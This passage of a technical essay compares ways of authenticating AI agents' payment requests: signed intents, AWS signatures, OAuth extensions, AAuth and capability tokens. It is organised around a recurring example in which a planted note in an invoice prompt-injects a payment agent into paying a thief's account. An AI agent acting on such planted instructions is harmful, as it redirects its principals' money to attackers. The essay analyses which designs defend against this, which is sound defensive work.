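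The office manager's signature on the intent covers the action a person authorised, so it does protect against the note. The service can require both signatures, with the manager's signed intent inside a request that the runtime signs. Together they would identify who approved the payment and which agent delivered it, and the service could refuse further requests from that agent if it turned out to be compromised.

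### Signing with a static secret

Signing every request does not necessarily get rid of static secrets. AWS's system, Signature Version 4, shows why. A customer has a long-lived secret access key, and AWS describes how the customer's software derives a signing key from it in four steps. Each step uses HMAC, a standard way to compute a MAC from a hash function:

> *k*₁ = HMAC("AWS4" + *secret*, *date*)
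>
> *k*₂ = HMAC(*k*₁, *region*)
>
> *k*₃ = HMAC(*k*₂, *service*)
>
> *k*₄ = HMAC(*k*₃, "aws4_request")

The software puts the request into a canonical form and hashes it. It then combines the hash with the time and a few other details, and computes a final HMAC over the result with the key *k*₄. AWS repeats the calculation and compares the two HMACs.

As with any MAC, the secret never travels over the network, so it can't leak from request logs. A thief who obtains only *k*₄ can use it for one day, in one region, with one AWS service.

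But the secret access key stays the same until somebody replaces it. A thief who copies it from a developer's machine can derive a signing key for any day. Signing wouldn't slow the thief down, because AWS's free tools sign requests automatically for anyone who supplies the secret. The Shai-Hulud worm searched for cloud credentials of this kind.

A newer version, Signature Version 4A, uses digital signatures instead of MACs. According to AWS, this means it needs to store only public keys to check requests. That limits the damage from a break-in at AWS, but it doesn't help a customer whose machine is compromised, because the customer's software calculates the private key from the same secret access key. AWS also offers temporary credentials, which limit how long a stolen copy remains useful.

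Signature Version 4 can also leave the body of a request unprotected. S3, AWS's file storage service, lets a sender write `UNSIGNED-PAYLOAD` where the hash of the body would normally go. AWS warns that someone who obtains a signed S3 request can change its unsigned parts and use it for up to 15 minutes. It recommends that customers set a rule requiring signed bodies.

### Reading with a token, acting with a signature

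A service can require a signature for each change but not for each read, which suits an agent that mostly looks things up. Ripple, a blockchain payments company, does this in its custody service, which holds digital assets for institutions. Ripple's *Authenticate API requests* explains that a user first signs a random string to obtain a bearer token, which lasts four hours by default and is enough for reading data. To create a transaction, add a user or change a policy, the user must also sign an intent for that change.

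Ripple's intents resemble the one for invoice 1187. Each contains its author, an expiry time, a unique identifier, the target domain (the part of the system it applies to) and the details of the operation. The user's software puts these into canonical form, hashes them with SHA-256 and signs the hash. The service then checks that the author of the intent is the person it issued the token to, so nobody can use their own token to submit an intent in a colleague's name.

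If the payments company in the example worked this way, a thief who stole the agent's token could read the firm's invoices for up to four hours. That might be a serious loss of privacy, but the thief could not pay anyone.

Some operations need a second person's approval. The approver signs a new statement that includes the signature from the original proposal, which ties the approval to that exact proposal. The service blocks people from approving their own proposals.

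Ripple's documentation also shows how easily canonical forms can go wrong. Its service removes empty ("null") fields before checking the signature, whereas RFC 8785 keeps them. A developer who used a standard RFC 8785 library and left a null field in the intent would get an invalid-signature error, as would one whose software added a line break at the end. These mistakes are safe because the service rejects the request, but they can be hard to track down.

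### What unforgeability guarantees

All of these designs that use digital signatures depend on a property called unforgeability. Cryptographers usually define it as a game. The attacker knows the public key *pk* and may ask the key holder to sign any messages *m*₁, …, *m*ₙ that the attacker chooses. The attacker wins by producing a new message *m*\*, which is not one of these, and a signature *s*\* for which

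> Verify(*pk*, *m*\*, *s*\*) = true

A signature scheme is unforgeable if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

Without the private key, nobody can get the service to accept an action that the key holder didn't sign. This applies even to someone who has collected every intent the firm ever sent, and to the agent and its runtime if they don't have the key.

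The guarantee also depends on the service actually checking signatures. Backman and colleagues point out that developers sometimes switch off signature verification while debugging. Requests with valid signatures still work, so nobody may notice if the checks stay off. They recommend also testing that the service rejects invalid signatures.

The definition doesn't address why the key holder signed. In the game, the attacker may choose messages for the key holder to sign, and the resulting signatures don't count as forgeries. When the runtime holds the key, an attacker can do the same through prompt injection, and the signature scheme will still have worked as designed.

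A person can sign the wrong thing too. The thief might have sent Lindqvist Paper's "new" bank details to the firm by letter a month earlier, and a colleague might have updated the records. The office manager's device would then copy account B from those records into the intent and sign it. The service would receive a valid signature from the right person for a payment the manager never meant to make.

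## How does this compare with OAuth?

OAuth is the usual alternative to giving a program an API key. It lets a person grant a program limited access to an account without handing over a password. *On Beyond OAuth*, a KuppingerCole conference talk, describes how people used to type their passwords into other companies' applications, so the service couldn't tell the application from the person. OAuth instead gives the application a token, which can represent both the person and the software acting for them.

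### What a token adds to a key

OAuth 2.0, the version in use today, has four parties. In the invoice example, the office manager is the resource owner, who can grant access to the firm's account, and the agent's runtime is the client. An authorisation server issues tokens, and a resource server holds the account and makes the payments. The payments company might run both servers. Before the agent can pay anything, they go through these steps:

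1. The runtime sends the manager's browser to the authorisation server, along with the runtime's client identifier and the scope it wants, such as `payments:create`.
2. The manager logs in there and approves the request.
3. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the runtime with a one-time code.
4. The runtime exchanges the code for an access token, and often also a refresh token, which it can use later to get new access tokens.
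5. The runtime attaches the access token to each payment request. The service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers the action.

A scope is a named permission that the service defines. A scope that covered only web addresses might have saved PocketOS's data. Access tokens often last about an hour, so a copy in an old log file is usually useless. The service can also identify which program is calling and who approved it, and the firm can revoke the agent's access without disrupting its other software.

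In step 5, however, the service applies much the same rule as it did for the API key. If the agent acts on the planted note, the service receives a valid token with the right scope and pays the thief. The access token is also normally a bearer credential, like the API key.

The Salesloft Drift theft of August 2025 showed how much damage stolen OAuth tokens can do. Drift is a website chatbot owned by the software company Salesloft. Many businesses had used OAuth to connect it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records. Attackers broke into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for these connections. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that the attackers used the tokens to export data from Salesforce between 8 and 18 August, and that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The attackers then searched the data for other secrets, including cloud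 access keys and passwords.

Salesforce's service accepted the requests because the tokens were valid, just as npm accepted the credentials that the Shai-Hulud worm stole. Expiry evidently didn't help much, since the attackers kept their access for at least ten days, until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. The attackers didn't need to manipulate Drift's AI chatbot. They could have done the same with tokens from any program connected to as many accounts.

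### Why OAuth stopped signing requests

OAuth originally required a signature on each request. In OAuth 1.0, released in 2007, the client signed the method, the address, the parameters, the time and a nonce. Most clients used HMAC with secrets they shared with the service, so the "signatures" were really message authentication codes. They covered the body of a request only if it was a web form, so they would not have covered the body of a JSON payment request like the one for invoice 1187.

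Many developers struggled with request signing in OAuth 1.0. The client and the service had to sort and encode every parameter in exactly the same way, and one misplaced character produced an error that was hard to trace. People who wanted something simpler argued that TLS, the encryption behind `https` addresses, already protected requests on the network. In 2012, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes most internet standards, released OAuth 2.0, which made bearer tokens sent over TLS the normal method.

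Eran Hammer, who had edited the specification for years, thought this was a mistake. He warned in 2010 that bearer tokens would fail once programs began to discover services for themselves, because a dishonest server that received a client's token could use it to impersonate the client. The danger was fairly remote at the time, since developers mostly chose each service in advance, but it is much greater for an AI agent that finds its tools while it runs. Hammer resigned in 2012 and took his name off the document.

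The argument for simplicity was also about security, because a scheme protects nobody if developers can't get it working. *Agent identity standardisation efforts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, credits OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect (a login standard built on it) with improving web security more than anything else, relative to what came before them. Later attempts to restore signatures ran into the old difficulty. In *HTTP Signed Messages*, Richer (2016) tried to design a signature for OAuth 2.0 requests that would stay valid when web software added headers and parameters before a request reached the application. That draft never became a standard, although RFC 9421 now does much the same job.

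### What each repair binds

Since 2012, the IETF has published several extensions that tie an OAuth token to something a thief doesn't have, or define more precisely what the token permits. These extensions protect different things, and a payments company could combine them.

In mutual TLS, both the client and the server prove their identity with certificates. RFC 8705 uses this to tie an OAuth token to the client's certificate. The authorisation server records a hash of the certificate with the token, and the payments service accepts the token only over a connection whose client has proved that it holds the matching private key. Someone who found the agent's token in a log could not use it without that key. But once the connection is open, the runtime can send any payment the token allows, including one to account B. A gateway that decrypts the request could also change the account before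 passing it on.

DPoP, short for "demonstrating proof of possession", works on each request. The client creates a key pair, and the authorisation server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends the token and a small signed proof. For invoice 1187, the signed part of the proof might be:

```
{ "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://payments.example/payments",
  "iat": 1796396460,
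  "jti": "e1j3VbKic8mQ",
  "ath": (hash of the access token) }
```

Each proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The address leaves out any query, the part after a question mark where some services expect details such as an account number. A service can also supply a nonce for the client to include, which stops an attacker with brief access to the key from preparing proofs for later.

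A DPoP proof doesn't cover the request body, so the same proof would work for a payment to account A or account B. RFC 9449, the DPoP standard, acknowledges this and says the body was left out to keep DPoP simple. Someone who intercepted the request after decryption could change the account and forward the request with the original proof. DPoP would have made the stolen Drift tokens useless without their private keys, but the thieves might have copied those too if Drift had stored them in the same cloud systems.

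*OAuth Proof of Possession Tokens with HTTP Message Signatures* (Richer, Parecki and colleagues, 2026) proposes using RFC 9421 to sign more of the request. The client signs the method, the full address including the query, and the token, and must add a time and a nonce. If there is a body, the client "should" also sign its hash, which in internet standards means it may omit the hash for a good reason. A payments service would therefore have to make the hash compulsory itself. The proposal dates from 2021, when some members of the IETF's OAuth working group questioned whether OAuth needed another method alongside mutual TLS and DPoP. The July 2026 draft still contains an editor's note about the need to explain when developers should use each method.

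None of these methods narrows what the token permits. Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) do that by replacing a scope such as `payments:create` with a structured description. The runtime could ask for this:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "amount": "480.00", "currency": "EUR" },
  "creditorName": "Lindqvist Paper",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "A" },
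  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1187"
}]
```

The authorisation server shows the manager these details and, if the manager approves, issues a token limited to them. If the runtime takes account A from the firm's records and requests the token before the agent opens the invoice, the planted note can't redirect the payment. If the agent later writes "B", the service will reject the payment because the token specifies "A". But if the agent reads the note first, it may put "B" in the token request. The manager then has to notice the unfamiliar account number on the approval page.

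This is the closest OAuth comes to a signed intent, and for many payments it may be enough. The main difference is that the evidence of approval comes from the authorisation server instead of the manager's own device. The manager approves the payment on a web page, and the server records the approval and issues the token. If the firm later denies approving the payment, an outsider has to trust the server's record. The payments company may run that server and could then alter the record, but it could not have forged a signature from the manager's device. The service must also make sure that the agent can't use the token twice, because describing a payment precisely doesn't limit how often it can be made.

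Token exchange (RFC 8693) deals with who is acting for whom. A program presents one token to the authorisation server and receives another, which may have a narrower scope or work at a different service. The new token can name both the person and the program:

```
{ "sub": "office-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "agent-7" },
  "scope": "payments:create" }
```

Here `sub` is the person whose authority the token carries and `act` is the party using it. If `agent-7` passes the job to another agent, a further exchange can put the new agent in `act` and nest `agent-7` inside it. However, under the standard, services are to treat earlier actors only as history and base their decisions on the current one. For invoice 1187, the token shows that `agent-7` is acting for the office manager but contains nothing about account A.

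Transaction tokens, which the OAuth working group is still drafting, preserve such information inside a company. When a payment request arrives, the payments company's systems issue a short-lived signed token containing the user, the program that made the request and details such as the amount and account. Each internal program passes the token on unchanged, so a compromised program between the gateway and the ledger can't replace A with B undetected. If the request already contained B when it arrived, the token will contain B too. According to notes from a July 2026 IETF meeting, Brian Campbell, who works on several of these standards, thinks OAuth is for requests from outside a company's systems, while newer standards for identifying programs apply inside.

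### The case for extending OAuth

Under MCP's optional authorisation rules, a tool server that an agent reaches over the web must use OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates OAuth 2.0 and removes some of its less safe options. The runtime must name the tool server when it asks for a token. The server must reject any token issued for a different server, and it must not pass the agent's token on to another service. When the runtime redeems the one-time code, it must also prove that it is the program that started the authorisation process.

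These rules partly address Hammer's warning. If the agent connects to a tool server that a thief controls, the thief receives a token that legitimate servers should refuse. But the access tokens are still bearer credentials, as Hardt points out, so anyone who steals one can use it at the server it was meant for. The rules also don't tie the token to a particular tool call, so an agent that has read the planted note can use its token to call the payment tool with account B.

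*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) proposes adding information about agents to OAuth and OpenID Connect so that a service can verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and what that person has permitted. The person would issue a signed delegation credential containing these facts and the agent's known limitations.

They illustrate the last point with a doctor who uses an agent in a telemedicine portal. The agent reads only text, but its login credentials make it look like the doctor. The portal gives it a patient's full record, including a specialist's video assessment, which the agent can't process. It makes a recommendation without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitation, it could have requested that a person review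 the video. Neither an API key nor a signature over the recommendation could convey that limitation. In the invoice case, the credential could set a spending limit, but it would protect account A only if its permissions specified which accounts were approved.

Businesses complain, more practically, that OAuth requires employees to approve every connection between every pair of applications. Parecki (2026), who works on OAuth standards at the identity company Okta, argues that both static API keys and repeated OAuth approvals "completely break down at scale". He and his co-authors propose the Identity Assertion grant, also known as Cross App Access, which uses the identity provider that a firm's staff already log in through. The agent's application requests a signed statement about the employee from the identity provider, addressed to one service. That service's authorisation server checks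 the statement and issues an access token without showing the employee an approval page.

Anthropic adopted the pattern for Claude in June 2026, according to Parecki. It lets a firm's administrators see and control which agents can connect to what, and employees no longer have to paste API keys into configuration files. But it moves the decision further from the individual action. An administrator would have approved the connection to the payments company months earlier, and the office manager would not approve anything about invoice 1187. The resulting access token is an ordinary OAuth token, so it needs DPoP or something similar to protect it from theft.

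Much of the industry favours securing agents with existing standards instead of new protocols. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include staff of Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, describes how to do this. According to the technology blog API Evangelist, it is the first document with real weight at the IETF to call long-lived keys in request headers unsuitable. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines several OAuth extensions to cover consent and delegation across companies.

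### Starting again with AAuth

Dick Hardt edited the final OAuth 2.0 specification, which dropped compulsory signatures, and he is a co-author of OAuth 2.1. He now thinks agents need a different protocol in which they sign every request. Version 11 of his AAuth draft appeared in September 2026. It is an individual draft, which anybody may submit to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed it. It is also changing quickly: the June version had four ways for an agent to gain access, and version 11 has five. (An unrelated 2025 draft by another author used the same name.)

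In AAuth, each running copy of an agent generates its own key pair. An agent provider, such as the company that makes the agent, issues an agent token that ties the public key to an identifier like `aauth:assistant-v2@agent.example`. The token should last no more than 24 hours. Any service can check it using the provider's published keys, so the agent doesn't have to register with the service first. The user chooses a person server, which represents them, handles approvals and keeps records. A service may also have an access server, which applies the service's policies.

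Hardt defines five access modes according to what the service needs to know before it acts:

| Access mode | What the service learns | Where it learns this |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which agent is calling | The agent provider |
| Resource-managed | Which person the agent acts for | The service's own login or approval page |
| Person identity | Which person the agent acts for | The person server |
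| Person server authorisation | The person, and the scope that the person approved | The person server |
| Federated authorisation | The person, and whether the service's policy allows the access | The service's access server |

A service can use different modes for different requests. The payments company might let an agent look up invoices once the company knows whose agent it is, but require an approved scope for payments. In resource-managed mode, the company can keep its existing OAuth system and wrap the OAuth token so that it works only with the agent's signature.

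In the three modes that involve a person server, the service does not receive the agent's identifier. Hardt wants users to be able to change agents without services favouring one company's product over another's. The service can still tell one public key from another, but it can apply a rule such as "no deletions by this brand of coding agent" only in the other two modes.

### What an AAuth signature covers

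AAuth uses RFC 9421 to sign the method, the domain, the path and the header that carries the agent's token. It covers the query or the body only if the service requires it. Hardt leaves that choice to each service because services accept many kinds of request, including large uploads that a program starts sending before it has the whole file. AAuth does require a hash of the body in requests to person servers and access servers, because those bodies determine what an agent may do.

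This default is too weak for invoice 1187, because the account number is in the body, which the default doesn't cover. A payments company that adopted AAuth would have to add the body's hash to its required components. The OAuth draft by Richer and colleagues has a better default, since it covers the query and at least recommends covering the body.

AAuth has no nonce, so a captured request may work again until its signature expires, which happens after 60 seconds unless the service sets a different limit. Hardt suggests that a service may record the key, time, method, domain and path of each recent request and refuse duplicates. Because the time is in whole seconds, an agent that paid two suppliers in the same second would produce two identical records, and the service would refuse the second payment. A payments company would do better to put its own unique identifier in the request body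 and require a signature over the body's hash.

Even a signature over the whole request body wouldn't stop the planted note, because the agent's runtime holds the key. The approval step offers more protection, and here AAuth does differ from OAuth. Instead of the client writing the request for access, the service issues a resource token, which is a signed description of the access the agent needs. The token names the service, the person and the requested scope, and includes a hash of the agent's public key. It should expire within five minutes.

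The agent sends the resource token to the person server, which asks the manager for approval if necessary and returns an auth token that the agent can use at the service. An attacker can't substitute a different service, because the real service signed the resource token. The agent may add a justification, but the person server must show the manager which words came from the agent and which from the service. This would help if the agent repeated the thief's story about Lindqvist Paper changing banks. The basic resource token still contains only a scope, so the manager might approve `payments:create` without seeing an account number. A companion draft allows more detailed descriptions and approval of single calls, which would bring AAuth closer to a signed intent.

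### Does OAuth need replacing?

Hardt explains why he didn't build AAuth from existing mechanisms such as mutual TLS and DPoP. Mutual TLS authenticates a connection, while AAuth lets a service ask for different evidence on different paths. Mutual TLS also requires a certificate for every client and stops working end to end when a proxy decrypts the traffic. DPoP ties a key to a client's existing OAuth token, whereas an AAuth agent can identify itself to a service with which it has no prior relationship.

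GNAP, which the IETF published in 2024 as a more flexible alternative to OAuth, shares several of AAuth's aims. Hardt objects that GNAP clients must deal with each access server directly, and that the protocol cannot pass a request for approval back through a chain of services to the user. He also thinks developers must make too many choices before two GNAP systems can work together.

He argues against extending OAuth because it would need different foundations. In OAuth, a client's identifier has meaning only at the server that issued it, clients must register in advance, anyone who steals a bearer token can use it, and services don't sign anything to identify themselves. He points to MCP, which adopted OAuth and immediately needed a way for agents to register automatically with newly discovered servers. An agent that registers this way gets a different identifier from each server.

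Some of these objections are weaker than they were. DPoP already fixes the problem with bearer tokens, and Hardt recommends it for existing OAuth systems. The identifier problem has a partial solution. In an example from Richer and colleagues, a client publishes its name and public key at a web address, then uses that address as its identifier with every server. The address normally identifies a program rather than each running copy of it, so AAuth's identifiers are still more specific. The resource token is harder to add to OAuth, because OAuth services check tokens but don't issue signed requests of their own.

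*Mission Architecture on AAuth*, a blog post by the designer of an OAuth extension called Mission-Bound OAuth, is a more sympathetic reply. It concedes that AAuth looks like a better base for agents than OAuth, with signatures and conversations about approval built in. But it objects that when one service calls another on an agent's behalf, the second may grant broader access than the first had. It also criticises AAuth for lacking a lasting record of what the user approved and a way to withdraw that approval before the tokens expire.

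The post discusses an earlier draft, and version 11 addresses part of the criticism. It defines how to revoke tokens, and the person server can keep a record of an approved "mission" and check later requests against it. Missions are written in ordinary language because Hardt doubts that all services could agree on a language for permissions. They are also optional, and without one, a chain of requests has no such overall limit.

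Perhaps the strongest argument for extending OAuth is that it would take less time than replacing it. IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026) record a June discussion in which George Fletcher counted 32 drafts on agents and delegation in six months, more than he could read. Pieter Kasselman distinguished work that could soon help existing OAuth users from replacing infrastructure, which might take nearly a decade. Hardt said that AAuth had three deployments and that OAuth lacked the right foundation, but that people whose needs OAuth met should keep using it. A payments company that wants to protect invoice 1187 next year could combine DPoP with Rich Authorization Requests without waiting for the debate to end.

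The table compares the evidence the payments service would receive in each case. It assumes that thieves can't copy private keys.

| Evidence | Can a thief use a stolen copy? | Does it fix account A? | Does it stop the planted note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Yes, until someone revokes it | No | No |
| OAuth bearer token | Yes, until it expires or someone revokes it | Only with Rich Authorization Requests | Only if the manager approved account A in the token |
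| DPoP-bound token | Not for new requests | The proof doesn't, but the token can, as above | Same as for a bearer token |
| AAuth request | Only to repeat the request, for about a minute | Only if the service requires the body's hash | No, unless the manager separately approved account A |
| Signed intent | Only to deliver the same payment, once | Yes | Yes, if the manager's device took account A from correct records |

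## How does this compare with capability-based access control?

With an API key or an ordinary OAuth token, the agent names the account to pay and the credential supplies the permission, so anyone who can change the name can redirect the payment. Some operating system designers who faced the same problem in the 1970s concluded that a program should receive the name and the permission together, in a single unforgeable token called a capability.

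### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler used in about 1977 by customers of Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A customer could give the compiler the name of a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a file called STAT in the directory SYSX, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file in that directory.

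That directory also held BILL, the billing records. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The customer had no right to change BILL, but the compiler did, so the operating system opened the file and the compiler overwrote the records.

The obvious fixes didn't work. The compiler couldn't refuse every file in SYSX, because some users had good reason to send output there. Refusing BILL by name would have left other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its own permission and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two sources of permission. Hardy says the problem arose because the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their permissions apart.

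In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT, and the customer would pass the compiler another for the debugging file. Each capability identifies a file and authorises writing to it. A customer without a capability for BILL couldn't pass one, so the compiler wouldn't need to check file names.

An agent with a payment key is in the compiler's position, because both the office manager and the author of the planted note can supply an account number. If the manager instead gave the agent a capability to pay account A, the agent could not pay account B, because the note would contain that account's number but give no permission to pay it.

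The compiler always used the file it was given, but an agent with capabilities for thirty suppliers has to choose one, and a planted note can influence the choice. The thief still couldn't get money sent to account B, but the agent might pay the wrong supplier. *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* (Bucci, Caballero and colleagues) describes the same danger when one delegation covers several resources, because the holder has to name the resource separately, which brings back the confused deputy problem.

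Most services use access control lists, which record who may use each resource. Rajani, Garg and Rezk, in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different, so the choice is more than a matter of notation. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) favours capabilities for short-lived agents because they are easier to scale and delegate. With lists, somebody would have to add and remove an entry for every agent, including those that exist for a few seconds.

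### Macaroons

An operating system can keep capabilities in memory that programs can't alter. Services on the internet need cryptography instead. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, built capabilities from message authentication codes. The service gives each macaroon an identifier and computes a first tag with a secret key *K* that only the service knows:

> *t*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

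Whoever holds the macaroon can add a restriction, called a caveat, by using the current tag as the key for the next one. Suppose the payments company gives the firm a macaroon with the tag *t*₀. The office manager's device adds four caveats for invoice 1187:

> *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "action = create_payment")
>
> *t*₂ = HMAC(*t*₁, "account = A")
>
> *t*₃ = HMAC(*t*₂, "amount ≤ 480.00 EUR")
>
> *t*₄ = HMAC(*t*₃, "time < 15:10")

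The device gives the agent the identifier, the caveats and *t*₄, but keeps the earlier tags. When the agent makes a payment, the service recomputes the whole chain from *K* and compares the result with *t*₄. It then checks that the payment satisfies every caveat.

The agent can narrow the macaroon further without contacting anyone, for example by adding "time < 15:05" with *t*₄ as the key before passing it to another agent. It can't remove the caveat about account A, because it would need *t*₁ to build a chain without it, and a key can't practically be recovered from the tag it produced. Adding "account = B" doesn't help the thief either, because every caveat must hold and no payment goes to both accounts.

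A caveat can also require evidence from a third party. The firm could require its accounting system to confirm that invoice 1187 is unpaid. The accounting system would supply the confirmation as a second macaroon, perhaps valid for only a few seconds. The agent's software ties the second macaroon to the original before sending both, so that a dishonest service can't reuse the confirmation elsewhere.

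A macaroon is still a bearer credential, so a thief can use it, but only within its caveats. Only the issuing service can check a macaroon, and, as with any MAC, the key used to check it can also be used to forge one. Birgisson and colleagues concede that the only real advantages of macaroons over certificate-based systems are efficiency and ease of adoption. On their test server, computing an HMAC took 2.8 microseconds, computing an RSA signature took 458, and generating an RSA key pair took 54,000. They also describe a caveat that requires the holder to sign a message with a particular private key, which adds proof of possession but also the time needed to compute a signature.

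### Chains of signed permissions

A certificate capability uses digital signatures instead of shared secrets. One key holder signs a statement granting a permission to another key, whose holder can then sign a statement granting a narrower permission to a third. The idea goes back to SPKI, a public-key system from the 1990s. Related modern systems include UCAN, ZCAP and Biscuit. Zelenka, who wrote UCAN's main specification, describes the aim as "sharing authority without sharing keys".

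Suppose the office manager lets an agent pay three suppliers, and the agent assigns invoice 1187 to a sub-agent. In simplified form, the service might receive:

```
Delegation 1: office-manager-1 to agent-7
  action: create_payment    accounts: A, C, D
  limit: 2000.00 EUR        expires: 18:00
  signed by office-manager-1

Delegation 2: agent-7 to sub-agent-3
  action: create_payment    accounts: A
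  limit: 480.00 EUR         expires: 15:30
  parent: delegation 1
  signed by agent-7

Invocation: sub-agent-3
  create_payment, invoice 1187, 480.00 EUR, account A
  nonce: 7c1e90b2
  proof: delegations 1 and 2
  signed by sub-agent-3
```

The service checks that `office-manager-1` controls the firm's money, that the recipient of each delegation signed the next statement, and that no delegation grants more authority than its parent. It also checks that the payment falls within every limit and that nobody has revoked a delegation or used the nonce before. The agent didn't need to contact the manager or the payments company to bring in the sub-agent.

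Attenuation needs an exact definition of "narrower", and systems differ on it. *AGENTCAP* (2026) allows a child permission only if

> *a*′ = *a*, *r*′ = *r*, *b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

where *a* is the action, *r* the resource, *b* the number of calls allowed, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed. The marks indicate the child's values. Because the resource must stay the same, a permission for accounts A, C and D could not become one for account A alone. The manager would have to issue a separate token for each account.

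A ZCAP delegation can narrow the resource it covers only by extending the resource's web address. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (2026), from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group that develops identity standards, points out that a ZCAP's limits don't cover the body of the request. The sub-agent's signature would cover an account number in the body, but the delegation could not restrict which number the sub-agent used. A payments company could solve this by giving each payee its own address, such as `/payees/lindqvist/payments`. UCAN can restrict the values in a request directly.

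A Biscuit token resembles a macaroon, except that anyone can check it. The signature on each block of the token covers the block's contents and the public key for the next block. A holder can add blocks, which can only restrict the token's permissions, or seal the token against further changes.

| Form | Who can check it | Does a stolen copy work? | Can it fix account A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaroon | The issuing service | Yes, unless a caveat requires a signature | Yes, with a caveat |
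| Biscuit | Anyone with the root public key | Yes, until it expires | Yes, with a rule |
| UCAN | Anyone with the chain and public keys | Not without the last private key | Yes, with a limit on the request's values |
| ZCAP | Anyone with the chain and public keys | Not without the last private key | Only if the web address identifies the account |

### What a chain costs

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, notes that MCP has no policy layer to govern permissions or support long chains of delegation. Several projects have tried to supply one. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), an internet draft, would add delegation chains with narrowing permissions to the token formats that OAuth systems already use. Prakash (2026) has built and measured a version based on Biscuit, described in *AIP* (Agent Identity Protocol).

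In Prakash's example, a person's system signs the first block, which allows a main agent to search and send email, with a budget of five dollars and a lifetime of 30 minutes. The main agent adds a block that lets a specialist agent search, with a budget of one dollar, and must give a reason for the delegation. The specialist sends both blocks to a search tool, which checks the signatures and limits. Afterwards, the specialist can add a signed block recording a hash of its result and the cost. The signature identifies who made the record but doesn't prove that the record is true.

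Checking a token without a delegation chain took 0.049 milliseconds in Rust. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five took less than a millisecond to check. In ten runs with two agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, creating, delegating and checking tokens took 2.35 of about 2,750 milliseconds, or 0.086%. Prakash ran the tests on one laptop-class chip with no real network, and did not compare the protocol with OAuth. Even so, signatures would have to be hundreds of times slower to matter compared with the time the model takes, so speed is a weak reason to choose macaroons for agents.

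The security results are less informative. Prakash made 600 attack attempts of six kinds, and the protocol rejected all of them. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds. The other two, delegating more times than allowed and leaving the reason blank, break rules that an ordinary signed token doesn't have. None of the attacks involved an agent misusing a permission while staying within its limits, which Prakash treats as something the protocol doesn't protect against.

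*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) reports similar success with a broker, a program of about 160 lines that checks every tool call. The broker blocked four attacks that succeeded against a default agent runtime: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an attempt to gain wider permissions and a compromised sub-agent. In this design too, an agent under an attacker's control can do anything its permission allows.

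Prakash calls his credentials "invocation-bound capability tokens", but the one in the example permits any search, not just one particular search. Someone who captures it can replay it until it expires, and the first version relies on lifetimes of under an hour instead of revocation. The budget is also a limit on each token, with no running total. An agent with a five-dollar budget could give ten sub-agents tokens with five-dollar budgets, and every token would pass. A payments service would have to track total spending itself, as *AGENTCAP* does for the number of calls.

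### A signed intent as the narrowest capability

Let *S*(*c*) be the set of actions that a credential *c* permits, and *n*(*c*) the number of times its holder may use it. Attenuation means that a child credential *c*′ satisfies *S*(*c*′) ⊆ *S*(*c*). The payment credentials discussed so far differ mainly in how large these values are:

| Credential | *S*(*c*) | *n*(*c*) |
|---|---|---|
| API key for payments | Every payment from the firm's account | Unlimited |
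| Delegation 2 | Payments of up to 480 euros to account A before 15:30 | Unlimited, unless the service sets a limit |
| Signed intent | 480 euros to account A for invoice 1187 | 1 |

A signed intent therefore behaves like a single-use capability with every parameter fixed. The only harmful actions a planted note can cause are those in *S*(*c*). Delegation 2 stops a payment to account B, but would allow the sub-agent to pay Lindqvist Paper twice because of a planted note.

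*Insuring Every Action* (2026) narrows capabilities this far. Each token contains an expiry time and the hash of one action in canonical form. The model can propose an action but never holds a credential. The token also contains a hash of the data behind the decision, so if Lindqvist Paper's record changed between approval and payment, the runtime would have to assess the payment again. But a control system issues these tokens, so they don't prove that the office manager approved anything.

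A signed intent also differs from most capabilities because it expresses a wish that the action happen. A capability to pay Lindqvist Paper permits a payment but doesn't request one. UCAN separates permission from intention by defining an invocation as a format for "expressing the intention to execute" a capability. The invocation in the example above looks almost identical to a signed intent for invoice 1187, but the sub-agent signed it. It shows that the sub-agent chose to make the payment and that the payment was within limits the manager had set, though the manager may never have seen the invoice.

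A signed intent also needs less secrecy than a bearer capability, which can leak just as an API key can and lets whoever steals it use everything in *S*(*c*). The Decentralized Identity Foundation calls bearer tokens dangerous "at any layer" of an agent system, partly because they tend to end up in the text that agents read.

### When a capability works better

Signed intents suit actions that somebody can describe in advance, but an agent often can't predict what it will need. Bucci and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays bills the day before they are due, to avoid late fees. With signed intents, the user would have to approve each bill, and might soon start clicking "OK" without reading. But an agent with broad permission to move money could put the savings into a risky investment. A capability limited to known payees and ordinary amounts is a reasonable compromise, though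 the agent can still make mistakes within those limits.

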